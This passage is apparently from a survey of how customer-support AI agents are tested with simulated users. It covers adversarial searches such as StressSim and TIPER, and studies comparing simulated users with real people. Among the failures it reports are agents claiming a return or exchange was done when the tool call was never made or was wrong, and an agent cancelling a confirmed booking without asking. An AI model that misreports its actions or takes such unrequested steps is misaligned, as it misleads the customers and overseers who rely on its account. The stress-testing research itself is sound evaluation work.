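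Language models can judge each transfer individually, but they often disagree. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) counts an appropriate transfer as a pass and uses five LLM judges, because a simple rule can't tell whether a transfer was appropriate. The strictest judge passed GPT-5.4 on 33.8% of conversations, and the most lenient on 58.6%. Across all the models, the judges' agreement on passes and failures averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. These figures cover every kind of outcome, so they don't show how much the judges disagreed about transfers in particular. A safer method is to decide beforehand which tasks should end in a transfer and make the transfer part of the correct outcome.

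The timing of a transfer matters too. In 2024, the online marketplace Taobao randomly assigned some of its customer-service workers to supervise an AI agent and take over when needed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues analysed 680,676 chats from this experiment in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026). Workers maintained service quality when they took over problems beyond the agent's abilities. Takeovers were less effective when the system called in a worker because the customer was already frustrated, and workers also sent fewer messages in those chats. Taobao didn't randomise the reason for each takeover, so the frustrated customers may also have had harder problems. Still, a visitor who reaches a human after her first complaint is probably easier to help than one who has first received repeated apologies from the agent, so testers should record when each transfer happens as well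 as whether it was correct.

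## Searching for the valid user an agent handles worst

Researchers chose in advance most of the difficult behaviours described so far, and a fixed list contains only problems somebody thought of. An agent may cope well with an angry visitor to Cambridge but still confuse her restaurant booking with her train booking when she switches quickly between them.

Agents also have different weak points. Sharma and colleagues ran the four hand-written behaviours from Shim and colleagues on 50 of τ-bench's shopping tasks and measured pass^4, the estimated chance that an agent succeeds four times out of four. Gemini 3.8 Flash's pass^4 fell from 0.320 with ordinary customers to 0.144 with customers who sent incomplete messages, but rose slightly to 0.392 with angry customers. Kimi K2.6 also scored 0.320 with ordinary customers, but its pass^4 fell to 0.168 with either behaviour. Testing with only angry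 customers would therefore have revealed Kimi's weakness but missed Gemini's.

Sharma and colleagues' method, StressSim, searches for the weak points of a particular agent. A program tries different ways for the simulated user to be difficult, keeps the ones that make the agent fail, and varies them. The user's goal stays the same, and the program rejects conversations in which the user withheld a necessary fact or stopped behaving like a customer.

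### A simulated user in three parts

StressSim uses a language model for three separate jobs:

- The *goal tracker* splits the user's goal into sub-goals, much as in the method of Mehri and colleagues. It marks each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or spoiled by a user error.
- The *turn planner* reads the goal, the conversation and the tracker's list, and decides what the user does next. It chooses which facts to give, what to ask, what tone to take, whether to make a deliberate mistake and whether to leave.
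- The *utterance writer* turns the plan into a message. It sees only the plan, and has no access to the conversation.

The search changes only the planner's instructions. These may describe tactics, such as holding back a detail until the agent asks for it, but they must not contain the facts of the task. They can still be closely tailored to the task. For example, one published set tells the user to get "the broken chair issue" resolved, so it would need rewriting to work for a different customer.

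Hiding the conversation from the writer makes some messages odd. In one published conversation, a customer says hello again halfway through. In another, a customer choosing a replacement office chair says "chef's knife ready", although neither of her orders contains a knife.

### Scoring each attempt

The search starts with one set of instructions and several variants that a language model has written. For each set, the simulated user has one conversation with the agent about the task. The program then calculates a score:

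R = −(S₁ + S₂ + … + S_m) / m − β × (1 − C)

Here, m is the number of sub-tasks, and each S is 1 if the agent completed that sub-task, according to the database, and 0 otherwise. C is 1 for a valid conversation and 0 for an invalid one. Sharma and colleagues set β, the penalty for an invalid conversation, to 5.

Suppose the visitor to Cambridge has two sub-tasks, her table and her train:

| What happens | Share completed | Valid | Score |
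|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes both bookings | 2/2 | Yes | −1 − 0 = −1 |
| The agent books the table but the wrong train | 1/2 | Yes | −0.5 − 0 = −0.5 |
| She never gives the party size, and the agent books nothing | 0/2 | No | 0 − 5 = −5 |

The program searches for higher scores, so it keeps the instructions that produced the second conversation. It doesn't choose the third, where the damage was greater, because the user caused that damage.

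A language model then reads the best valid attempts, including their failed sub-goals and excerpts from the conversations, and writes variations of the instructions. The program tests these, keeps the best of the old and new sets, and repeats. This is a *genetic* search because each round creates variations of the most successful candidates. Sharma and colleagues ran four rounds, with 20 conversations per task in total.

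The size of β probably matters less than they suggest. A valid conversation always scores between −1 and 0, so if β is above 1, no invalid conversation can beat it. Valid conversations therefore rank above invalid ones whether β is 2 or 10, and raising it could affect the search only through the scores shown to the model that rewrites the instructions. In a test on MultiWOZ, the higher value raised the share of conversations that were valid on the first attempt from 90% to 98%, and Kimi K2.6's pass^4 from 0.340 to 0.420. But with 50 tasks, the change in validity comes from only four conversations.

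Testing each candidate once also makes the search noisy. Gemini 3.8 Flash fails about 41% of shopping tasks with an ordinary user, so a mediocre set of instructions can easily score well by luck. This noise should make the search less effective but not inflate its results, as long as the final scores come from new conversations.

### What makes a conversation valid

One requirement for a valid StressSim conversation is that the user states every fact the agent needs before the agent supplies it. If the agent guesses a fact first, such as that six people are coming, the user gets credit for it only if she explicitly confirms it.

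Second, the user must pass five checks on her behaviour:

- She sounds natural, like a real customer and unlike somebody auditing the software.
- She doesn't contradict her earlier requests.
- She lets the task progress once the agent has reasonably clarified things.
- She doesn't keep repeating the same request, correction or complaint.
- She is genuinely trying to reach her goal.

She may still be frustrated, cautious or confused. LLM judges make all these decisions, and failing any one check makes the conversation invalid.

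Two people checked the judges' work on 100 conversations, about half of which the judges had marked invalid. The table gives their agreement as Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| | Judge and first person | Judge and second person | The two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.729 | 0.968 | 0.768 |
| Consistent | 0.852 | 1.000 | 0.852 |
| Progressing | 0.919 | 0.948 | 0.921 |
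| Not repetitive | 0.908 | 1.000 | 0.908 |
| Goal-seeking | 0.787 | 0.928 | 0.812 |
| Required facts given | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.525 |
| Valid overall | 0.679 | 0.840 | 0.839 |

Agreement was weakest on whether the user had given the required facts. The published rates imply that the judge found missing facts in 13 conversations. One person agreed with the judge on three of these and the other on eight, and neither found a missing fact that the judge had overlooked. So the judge is too strict here, which wastes conversations but doesn't blame the agent unfairly. The two people disagreed with each other quite often, so the rule may be unclear.

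Mistakes in the other direction are more serious, because they let an invalid conversation count against the agent. The judge passed 51 of the 100 conversations. One of the two people would have rejected five of those, and the other would have rejected three. These mistakes are too few to explain the main results. Suppose a tenth of Gemini 3.8 Flash's shopping conversations with StressSim were invalid and the agent had failed all of them. Removing them would raise its success rate from 38.4% to about 43%, still far below the 58.8% it had with an ordinary user.

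However, both people used the same written rules as the judge. Their agreement shows that the judge applies the rules roughly as a person would, but the customer with the chef's knife suggests that the rules can allow some strange behaviour.

### Less reliable agents

Sharma and colleagues used 50 tasks from each benchmark and collected five valid conversations per task. "Single attempt" is the average success rate, and the last column is the lowest pass^4 that any of the four hand-written behaviours produced:

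| Agent | Single attempt, ordinary user | Single attempt, StressSim | pass^4, ordinary user | pass^4, StressSim | pass^4, harshest hand-written user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **τ-bench shop** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.268 | 0.240 | 0.076 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.552 | 0.272 | 0.320 | 0.000 | 0.168 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.588 | 0.384 | 0.320 | 0.100 | 0.144 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.480 | 0.332 | 0.296 | 0.112 | Not tested |
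| **τ-bench airline** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.096 | 0.104 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.408 | 0.348 | 0.200 | 0.072 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.380 | 0.288 | 0.244 | 0.076 | 0.156 |
| **MultiWOZ** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.800 | 0.636 | 0.532 | 0.168 | 0.044 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.924 | 0.784 | 0.820 | 0.384 | 0.208 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.940 | 0.856 | 0.916 | 0.620 | 0.160 |

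StressSim lowered pass^4 wherever it wasn't already zero. On the shopping tasks, pass^4 fell by 69% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and 62% for GPT-5.6-sol. Between 90% and 100% of StressSim's conversations were valid on the first attempt, so the drops didn't come from simulated users withholding information.

Sharma and colleagues report that task completion fell by 70% on average. That figure fits pass^4, but average success on a single attempt fell by only about 19% over the same nine combinations of agent and benchmark. The agents mainly became less reliable. GPT-5.6-sol's chance of succeeding at least once in four shopping attempts fell only from 0.704 to 0.632, so it could still do most of the tasks it could do before.

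On MultiWOZ, a handwritten behaviour in which customers asked for unavailable services lowered pass^4 more than the search did. This was true for all three agents, and the gap was widest with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Sharma and colleagues point out that fewer of the conversations with the handwritten behaviour were valid on the first attempt, at 80% and 84% for two of the agents. But that doesn't explain the gap with Gemini 3.8 Flash, where 98% were valid.

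A likelier reason is that StressSim's user wasn't allowed to ask for such things. The published MultiWOZ instructions forbid the user to invent preferences, so it could never have asked for a window table. Because a search can find only what its rules permit, a tester should also run the hand-written behaviours.

The comparison also favours StressSim because it chose new instructions for each task after 20 trial conversations, while each hand-written behaviour was the same for all 50 tasks. Some of StressSim's advantage may come simply from being able to choose. A fairer comparison would give the hand-written behaviours the same 20 trials per task, five each, and use whichever was hardest for that task.

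More searching seems to find harder users, up to a point. With Gemini 3.8 Flash on the shopping tasks, pass^4 was 0.168 after 10 trial conversations per task and 0.100 after 20. Forty trials didn't lower it further, but they cut the chance of at least one success in four from 0.668 to 0.568. The scores in the table are therefore for the worst user found in a few trials, and a worse one may exist.

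Two choices in the set-up limit how far the scores apply to a real service. All the agents ran with low reasoning effort to save money, and an agent that thinks for longer might notice more of its own mistakes. Sharma and colleagues also discarded invalid conversations and retried each task up to 15 times. Few StressSim conversations needed a retry, but with hand-written angry customers and GPT-5.4-nano on the shopping tasks, only 46% of conversations were valid on the first attempt. Where many conversations were discarded, the selection could have made the hand-written customers look either harder or easier to handle.

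### Tactics that don't transfer

If every agent had the same weak points, a company could run the search once and reuse the result. Sharma and colleagues tested this on the shopping tasks by giving one agent the instructions that the search had found for another:

| Agent under test | Instructions found with | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | None (ordinary user) | 0.320 |
| | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.184 |
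| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.100 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | None (ordinary user) | 0.296 |
| | GPT-5.4-nano | 0.264 |
| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.304 |
| | GPT-5.6-sol | 0.112 |

The instructions found with GPT-5.4-nano had some effect on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but neither set of instructions found with another model had a clear effect on GPT-5.6-sol. This is the best argument against relying on a fixed list, because tactics that worked on two agents would have made GPT-5.6-sol look robust. It also means a company would have to repeat the search whenever it changed the model behind its agent.

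To see what the search had found, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5.5 extract the tactics from the final instructions and then grouped similar ones together. The shares below can add up to more than 100%, because one set of instructions may use several tactics. The examples are invented:

| Tactic | MultiWOZ | τ-bench | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back a fact until a certain point | 48% | 34% | She gives the party size only after the agent has found a restaurant |
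| Referring to something said earlier | 50% | 0% | "Book it for the day I mentioned" |
| Asking for a ranked or relative option | 36% | 0% | "The first train after nine" |
| Asking what is confirmed and what is only possible | 24% | 8% | "Is the table booked, or just free?" |
| Combining several items or actions | 0% | 18% | "Return the lamp and exchange the chair, but leave the desk" |
| Holding back or changing her mind before confirming | 6% | 14% | "Wait, don't submit that yet" |
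| Asking for things in an order that causes trouble | 0% | 8% | She exchanges one item before mentioning another, in a shop that allows one exchange |
| Typos and fragments | 10% | 0% | "tabel 6 sun" |

Most of these customers are reasonable. Anger isn't a separate tactic, although the published instructions often ask for a rushed or stressed tone. Typos are fairly rare. The agents mostly had trouble keeping track of what the customer had said and what they themselves had already done. Of the tactics, having the customer change her mind comes closest to changing the task, so it needs the most careful checking.

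### Three published failures

One MultiWOZ customer books a table for six at the Lucky Star at 12:00 on Sunday, and GPT-5.4-nano gives her a reference number. Her next task is to find a train on Monday, but she doesn't mention a train. She asks, "What time after 16:45 on Monday--like 17:00-ish?" The agent takes this to be about the restaurant, cancels the Sunday booking and makes a new one for Monday at 17:00. It tells her about the change, but she ignores it and asks about trains to London.

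The agent deserves to fail because it cancelled a confirmed booking without asking. But the question was very unclear, and many people would have assumed she meant the restaurant too. Most real customers would also have objected when the agent announced the new day. The conversation is good evidence that the agent acts too quickly on an unclear message, but weaker evidence that customers would lose their bookings this way.

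The agents are more clearly at fault in the two shopping examples. In the office chair conversation, the customer chooses a black leather replacement and confirms it. GPT-5.4-nano tells her it has submitted the exchange, but its tool call exchanges the chair for the same chair. In the other example, a customer wants to return a kettle and a keyboard from a parcel sent to the wrong address. Kimi K2.6 reports that the return is in the system and gives the refund amount, but it never called the return tool. It then answers four more messages about the return label without correcting the error.

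A final-state check catches both failures, which neither customer could see.

### One difficult customer for many tasks

StressSim tests its instructions on the same tasks it used to find them, so its results don't show whether a tactic would work on a new task. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, looked for a single difficult character that works throughout a domain. Their method, TIPER, divides the tasks into three groups, using the first to invent characters, the second to choose between them and the third only for the final test.

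In TIPER, a language model reads conversations between the agent and a simulated user playing the current character, looks for a weakness in the agent and rewrites the character to exploit it. TIPER keeps a new character only if it lowers the agent's score and the simulated user makes a mistake in few of the failed conversations. It keeps several characters at once because one may be hard for the agent on tasks where another is easy.

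With GPT-5.4 as the agent, the chosen character lowered average success on new tasks by 5.8 to 33.7 points in all 12 domains tested. Success fell from 81.5% to 56.2% in telecom and from 78.4% to 71.6% in the shop. Xie and colleagues repeated the search for six other agents in four of the domains, and success fell in every case. On the mathematics tasks, however, it fell by 33.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 0.8 for GLM-5.2, which again suggests that agents differ in what they find hard.

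They also compared TIPER with fixed behaviours from Shim and colleagues and with another search method, using two agents in four domains. TIPER lowered the score most in all eight cases, typically by 7.5 points more than the best alternative. The simulated user made a serious mistake in at most 2.5% of the failed conversations with TIPER's characters, compared with up to 21.4% for the alternatives.

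Xie and colleagues also checked 872 conversations from τ-Trait, He and colleagues' benchmark. In 244 of them (28.0%), the simulated user made a mistake serious enough to spoil the task. This supports the suspicion that simulator errors caused part of the drop in τ-Trait scores. It also shows why a search for failures needs a validity check, since a program rewarded for low scores could otherwise learn to produce users that make such mistakes.

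### Searching over replies, weaknesses and policies

Other methods vary the replies, the difficulty or the tasks instead of the user's general behaviour. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) searches for replies that would send a conversation in a new direction. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2026) uses a program to predict an agent's weaknesses and adjust the difficulty of the tests. *IntellAgent* (Levi and Kadar, 2025) generates new tasks from a company's policies.

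| Method | What it varies | What guides it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| StressSim | The user's tactics for one task | The agent's failures, with a penalty for invalid users | 20 trial conversations per task |
| Diversity-guided simulation | One reply in an existing conversation | How different the reply is from the original | About 3,300 agent tokens per new branch |
| Agent-Testing Agent | The weakness tested and the difficulty | A judge's score for the last test | 18 conversations, 20 to 30 minutes |
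| IntellAgent | The policies a task involves | Random sampling at a chosen complexity | 1,000 conversations per domain |

Diversity-guided simulation (DIVERT) saves the complete state of a conversation, including the database, before every user message. A language model then picks the message where a different reply would change the agent's behaviour most and writes three alternatives. The program chooses the one least similar in meaning to the original and continues the conversation from the saved state, so the agent doesn't have to repeat the greeting and identity check each time.

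A complete airline conversation used 4,069 agent tokens on average, and a branch used 3,273, about 20% fewer. Choosing the message and writing the alternatives takes another 430 tokens, but a cheaper model can do that. Nakash and colleagues estimate that ten full conversations and 12 branches for each of 278 τ-bench tasks would cost $222 in output tokens with GPT-5, or $556 with Claude Opus, at the prices they used.

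With 12 conversations per task and GPT-OSS-120B as the agent, ordinary repetition found 13.6 failed conversations per 100,000 agent tokens. Replacing four of the 12 with DIVERT branches raised this to 16.2. The number of tasks with at least one failure rose only from 78 to 81, averaged over three domains. The task count is more useful to a developer, because several branches from one conversation may all repeat the same mistake. Branching without writing new replies found more failures per token, but in fewer tasks (75).

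DIVERT also has weaker safeguards than StressSim. A language model compared individual messages with the purpose of the task and marked 25.3% of the new replies as off target, compared with 28.1% of the original ones. The new replies were thus no worse than the originals, but this check doesn't show whether a user gave every necessary fact or invented any.

In the published example, a customer wants to cancel a flight, and the airline's records show no insurance. In the new branch, she supplies an insurance confirmation number, and the agent cancels the booking. This is a real failure, because the agent should have trusted the records. But the customer is now breaking the rules by giving false evidence, and a company would want to count her separately from honest customers.

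The Agent-Testing Agent starts by reading the code of the agent under test, asking the developer questions and searching the web for common failures in similar systems. It then lists possible weaknesses and runs three conversations for each. Difficulty runs from 1 to 10 and starts at 5.5. A score of 8 out of 10 on the first test raises the difficulty to about 7.2, and a score of 3 lowers it to about 3.8. The program therefore looks for the difficulty at which the agent begins to struggle, whereas StressSim looks for the hardest user it can find.

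Komoravolu and Mrini tried the program on a travel planner and on an agent that writes Wikipedia-style articles. One run used about 232,000 tokens for 18 conversations. Ten professional annotators took ten days, including scheduling. Five of the ten complained about the travel planner's tone, a problem the program did not detect.

According to the abstract, the program found more diverse and severe failures than the annotators did. The travel planner's scores don't support this well. The program tested five areas that no annotator had mentioned, but the agent did not fail severely in four of them, scoring between 8.2 and 8.9 out of 10. It scored 5.8 in the fifth, unsafe or illegal requests. The evidence is better for the article writer, which scored 3.5 when given contradictory instructions. In both cases, the model that wrote the tests also graded them, and there was no database to check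 its grades against.

IntellAgent builds a graph of the company's policies, each with a difficulty rating. A language model estimates how likely each pair is to come up in the same conversation. The program picks a total difficulty and a starting policy, then moves at random from policy to policy, favouring likely pairs, until their difficulty ratings reach the total. Another model turns the resulting list into a customer and the database records she needs. In one example, a customer wants to change her address and, partway through, asks about her husband's order, which the agent must not discuss.

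Levi and Kadar generated 1,000 tasks for each of τ-bench's two original domains and tested six models from 2024. Success fell as tasks became more complex, but at different rates for different models. Gemini 1.5 Pro was well ahead of GPT-4o-mini on airline tasks up to complexity level 10, after which they did about equally well. All the models had trouble following rules on getting the customer's consent, which τ-bench's final-state check can't test.

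The models' scores correlated with their τ-bench scores at 0.98 for the airline and 0.92 for the shop. This is modest evidence that generated tasks can replace hand-written ones, because the comparison covered only six models and the policies and tools came from τ-bench itself. IntellAgent also doesn't use its results to choose later tasks, so if an agent fails every task that involves a refund, the program still samples refunds no more often than before.

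### Worst-case and typical performance

Some of these methods look for the worst customer, and others try to cover a wide range. The results answer different questions. Let P(u) be the share of customers who behave like user u, and S(u) the agent's success rate with them. Then:

Typical performance = the sum of P(u) × S(u) over all users

Worst-case performance = the lowest S(u) among valid users

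Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks for most visitors to Cambridge, but only 30% for those who ask about a train without using the word "train". If one visitor in ten does this, the average completion rate is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30% = 84%. If only one in a thousand does, the average is 89.9%. The worst-case completion rate is 30% in both cases.

StressSim estimates the worst case, so GPT-5.6-sol's pass^4 of 0.112 does not predict how the model would perform in a real shop. Nor does the score describe one kind of customer, because StressSim chooses a user separately for each of the 50 tasks. The result is still useful before a release, because a customer who can get an agent to report a return it never made has revealed a fault worth fixing, even if few people would write to it that way.

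One way to combine the two questions is to look for failures that are also likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) does this for systems tested in a simulator. It rewards a search for causing a failure and for using probable events to get there, so the search finds the most likely route to a failure. Applying this to customers would require estimating how likely people are to write each message. A language model can supply a probability, but that probability would reflect the model's own writing, which tends to be too cooperative.

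*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) searches for realistic users, regardless of whether they make the agent fail. Its program generates characters, then rewrites its own code to make them more like real users. For the shop and airline tasks, the realism score depends on how closely the simulated conversations resemble 495 human ones in 19 measurable features, such as message length and how often the user pushes back, and on whether the characters cover the same range of behaviour as the people. An agent's average score with these characters is a better guide to typical performance than its score with StressSim, if the people in those 495 conversations behave like the company's own customers.

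If a search finds that an agent confuses the table with the train when a customer switches tasks without saying so, a company with its own chat records could count how often real customers do this. Levi and Kadar similarly suggest that IntellAgent use figures from real conversations, instead of the language model's guesses, to estimate which policies occur together.

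## How closely simulated users match people

A simulated user can write like a person, act like a person, or give agents the scores they would get from people, and success at one doesn't guarantee the others. Suppose a simulated customer types "table 6 sun", as a person might, but always notices when the agent books Saturday instead and corrects it. An agent that makes this mistake will do better with this simulated customer than with people who overlook it. Another simulated customer might write stiff, perfect sentences that don't sound like a real customer's, but still give the agent roughly the right score because it misses the mistake as often as people do.

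A simulated user can rank agents correctly even when it overstates their scores. If two agents complete 60% and 50% of tasks with people but 80% and 70% with a simulated user, the ranking is right but both scores are 20 points too high. A company could use that result to choose between the agents, but not to predict how many customers will fail to book a table.

### Training a model to write like a user

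In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 English conversations between people and ChatGPT. They had GPT-4o summarise what each person wanted, leaving out the details. UserLM-8b learned to predict the person's next message, and when the person would stop, from this summary and the conversation so far.

UserLM-8b sounds much more human than a prompted assistant. A program that detects AI-written text gave its opening messages an average score of 80 out of 100 for human authorship, while real messages scored 90 and GPT-4o playing a user scored 3. UserLM-8b was also better at staying in its role. In one test, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, as the user, answered its own question 61% of the time, and UserLM-8b did so 6% of the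 time.

Naous and colleagues then had each simulated user work through 65 mathematics and programming tasks with GPT-4o as the assistant. The assistant scored 74.6% when GPT-4o played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The researchers consider the lower score more realistic, but no people attempted these tasks, so the experiment can't show which score is closer to what the assistant would get with human users.

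UserLM-8b also made the tasks harder in ways that may have little to do with realism. It passed on about 76% of the necessary information, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o, and was far more likely to add requirements, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands. People also leave out information and add requirements, but without human conversations on the same tasks, there is no way to tell whether they do so as often as UserLM-8b.

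### People and simulated users on the same tasks

Zhou and colleagues directly compared simulated users with people on τ-bench. They had 451 people and 31 simulated users attempt the same tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout. Three people attempted each task, so the researchers could also measure how much people differ from one another.

The simulated users were wordier and more polite than people. People used three words or fewer in 29.0% of their messages, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o used polite words such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people. In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asks for a name and postcode, the person types only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The person took eight turns to finish the task, compared with three for GPT-4o.

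The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. Its completion rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, up to 77.8%, and lower with UserLM-8b and three other models trained to imitate people. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' trouble following complicated instructions. UserLM-8b, for example, put nearly twice as many order numbers and other identifiers in each message as people did, and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. A low score for the agent therefore does not show that the simulated user was realistic.

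A summary index out of 100 combines four aspects of behaviour with the agent's success rates and the user's ratings of the agent. The best simulated user, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while people compared with other people scored 92.7. Outside the GPT family, generally stronger models were not reliably better at playing users, so there is little reason to expect the next model to close the gap by itself.

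Models often rank differently on different parts of the index. Of the 16 models in the main results, GPT-4o had one of the lowest scores for communication style (31.5) but came closest to people on task outcomes. When tasks were sorted by difficulty, the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points. Qwen3-235B had the best style score (60.8), and its gap was 11.7 points. The difference between the two gaps is too small to be confident in, but Qwen3-235B's much higher style score did not come with more accurate predictions of the agent's success with people.

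A realistic-sounding prompt can even make the predictions worse. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They tried this on 50 tasks:

| | People | Ordinary prompt | More human prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with polite words | 11.0% | 44.0% | 28.0% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32.0% | 43.0% | 38.0% |
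| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6.0% | 7.0% | 13.0% |
| Messages containing a dash | 1.7% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Messages with emotional words | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages suggesting another approach | 12.0% | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Average gap in the agent's success rate | | 18 points | 29 points |

The prompt made the simulated user less polite and less hasty, as intended. But it also made the user express too much uncertainty and show less emotion, despite the instruction to get frustrated. A check of politeness alone would have missed these problems and made the new prompt look like an improvement. Fifty tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and a better prompt might work.

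The human conversations in this comparison are tidier than those with real customers. The participants were playing assigned customers, and the researchers used GPT-5 to remove conversations in which someone had played the part badly. This filter can remove mistakes that real customers also make, such as misreading an order confirmation.

### When the average is right by accident

Seshadri and colleagues ran shopping tasks five times each with GPT-4o as both agent and user. They then selected 18 tasks, three for each number of successes from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by design. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria tried the same tasks with the same agent.

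White American participants who mainly speak Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, almost exactly the simulated rate. But the overall rates matched only because errors at different levels of difficulty cancelled out. Within those levels, the two rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points. The match was worse for Black participants who mainly speak African American Vernacular English, who succeeded 39.4% of the time, with an average gap of 20.3 points. The difference between the two groups remained after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. Differences between the countries were small enough to be due to chance.

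Simulation underestimated people's success on some tasks and overestimated it on others. Across all American participants, the success rate was 30.8% on tasks the simulated user never completed, but only 39.0% on tasks it completed three times in five. Part of this pattern probably comes from how the tasks were sorted. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the "impossible" tasks probably failed every run by chance. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with a less polite user, 11 of the 18 tasks changed difficulty level. They attribute this to the prompt, but chance could explain much of it.

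The less polite simulated user matched some people better and others worse, so a single simulated user can't represent everyone. The average gap shrank by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and grew by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

The reasons for failure differed as well. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and decided who was to blame:

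| Failed conversations with | Agent to blame | User to blame | Both to blame | Another cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | 48.9% | 40.0% | 2.2% | 8.9% |
| People | 24.5% | 62.2% | 11.1% | 2.2% |

A developer who looked only at failures with simulated users would spend most of their time on the agent's own mistakes. Helping customers explain what they want might do more good when the users are real people.

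### Medical advice

The clearest case of a misleading simulation comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written scenarios describing symptoms they might have at home. Participants had to choose the right level of care, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and name conditions that might be responsible. Doctors had agreed on the answers beforehand. Some participants could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or a health website.

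The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, told it that it had no medical knowledge, and let it consult the same three models in 300 conversations.

| | Model given the full scenario | People consulting a model | Simulated patients consulting a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | Below 34.5% | 60.7% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | Below 44.2% | 57.3% |

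People who consulted a model were worse than the control group at naming conditions and no better at choosing the level of care. Someone who saw only the simulated results would probably have expected the models to help.

Simulation also failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients were 10 points more accurate about the level of care, people were only 2 to 3 points more accurate. For naming conditions, the accuracy of simulated patients and people was unrelated. The simulated patients also varied too little, choosing the right level of care either every time or never in 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model.

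Bean and colleagues read 30 of the human conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the first message left out important information, and only seven of those participants supplied more symptoms later. Models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or slightly more, but people often left it out of their final answer.

This last problem limits how far the result applies to booking agents. The patient had to give the final answer, so a simulated patient could draw on GPT-4o's medical knowledge regardless of its prompt. In a table booking, the agent takes the final action, not the visitor. But visitors, like patients, can still leave out details, such as the party size in a booking.

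The choice of comparison group also matters. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o was the simulated patient most similar to three physicians who played patients. But physicians know which symptoms are worth mentioning, and many participants in the British study did not.

### Ranking assistants

A developer choosing between models may only need simulated users to rank them in the same order as people do. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for mathematics tutoring or document writing, then rated the model. GPT-4o played the same users with the same problems, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the results.

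With an ordinary prompt, the simulated student wrote about 90 words per message, compared with 16 for people. The researchers then used each person's real conversation to write a profile of their knowledge, preferences, writing style and ways of interacting, such as how often they asked for clarification. With the best profiles, the correlation between simulated and human ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. A correlation of 1 would mean that both sets of ratings gave the same order.

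How users interacted mattered more than how they wrote. Copying writing style alone had little effect on the correlation, and the best profile for tutoring contained only interaction habits. Typos and missing capitals make a simulated user look convincing, but they apparently have little effect on how well a capable assistant performs.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, for two reasons. They compare 27 groups, each combining one model with one level of difficulty or type of document. If people and simulated users both give lower ratings on hard problems, the correlation will rise even if the simulated users are poor at ranking the models. The profiles may also contain hints about how well the model did. A student with a bad tutor will have asked for clarification often, and the profile then records this as a trait of the student. Profiles taken from the same people's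 conversations with a different model would avoid this.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that how closely a simulated user resembles people is separate from how well it ranks agents. The researchers, a different group from the one that ran the τ-bench comparison, tested six simulated users on 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents to build things like websites and games. The simulated user from *SimulatorArena* produced the agent ranking closest to the reference ranking. Another, which the researchers had designed themselves, best reproduced how people behaved, both individually and collectively.

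They also checked whether measures of realism detect a bad simulated user. They introduced ten faults, such as changing the user's goal, ending too early, approving broken work or favouring one agent, and compared the scores with those of unaltered users. Measures adapted from *SimulatorArena* detected six of the ten. Two other sets of measures detected five and six, and those from the τ-bench comparison detected none. None of the four sets detected favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranking. Some of the combined scores went up when users approved broken work.

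Zhou, Hsu and colleagues propose new measures that catch all ten. This is partly expected because they designed the measures with these gaps in mind, while the older ones were built for other tasks. But a tester can copy the method with little effort by telling the simulated visitor to accept any booking, including Saturday's, and checking whether the realism score falls. If it doesn't, the score fails to measure something important.

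### Matching failures in mental-health support

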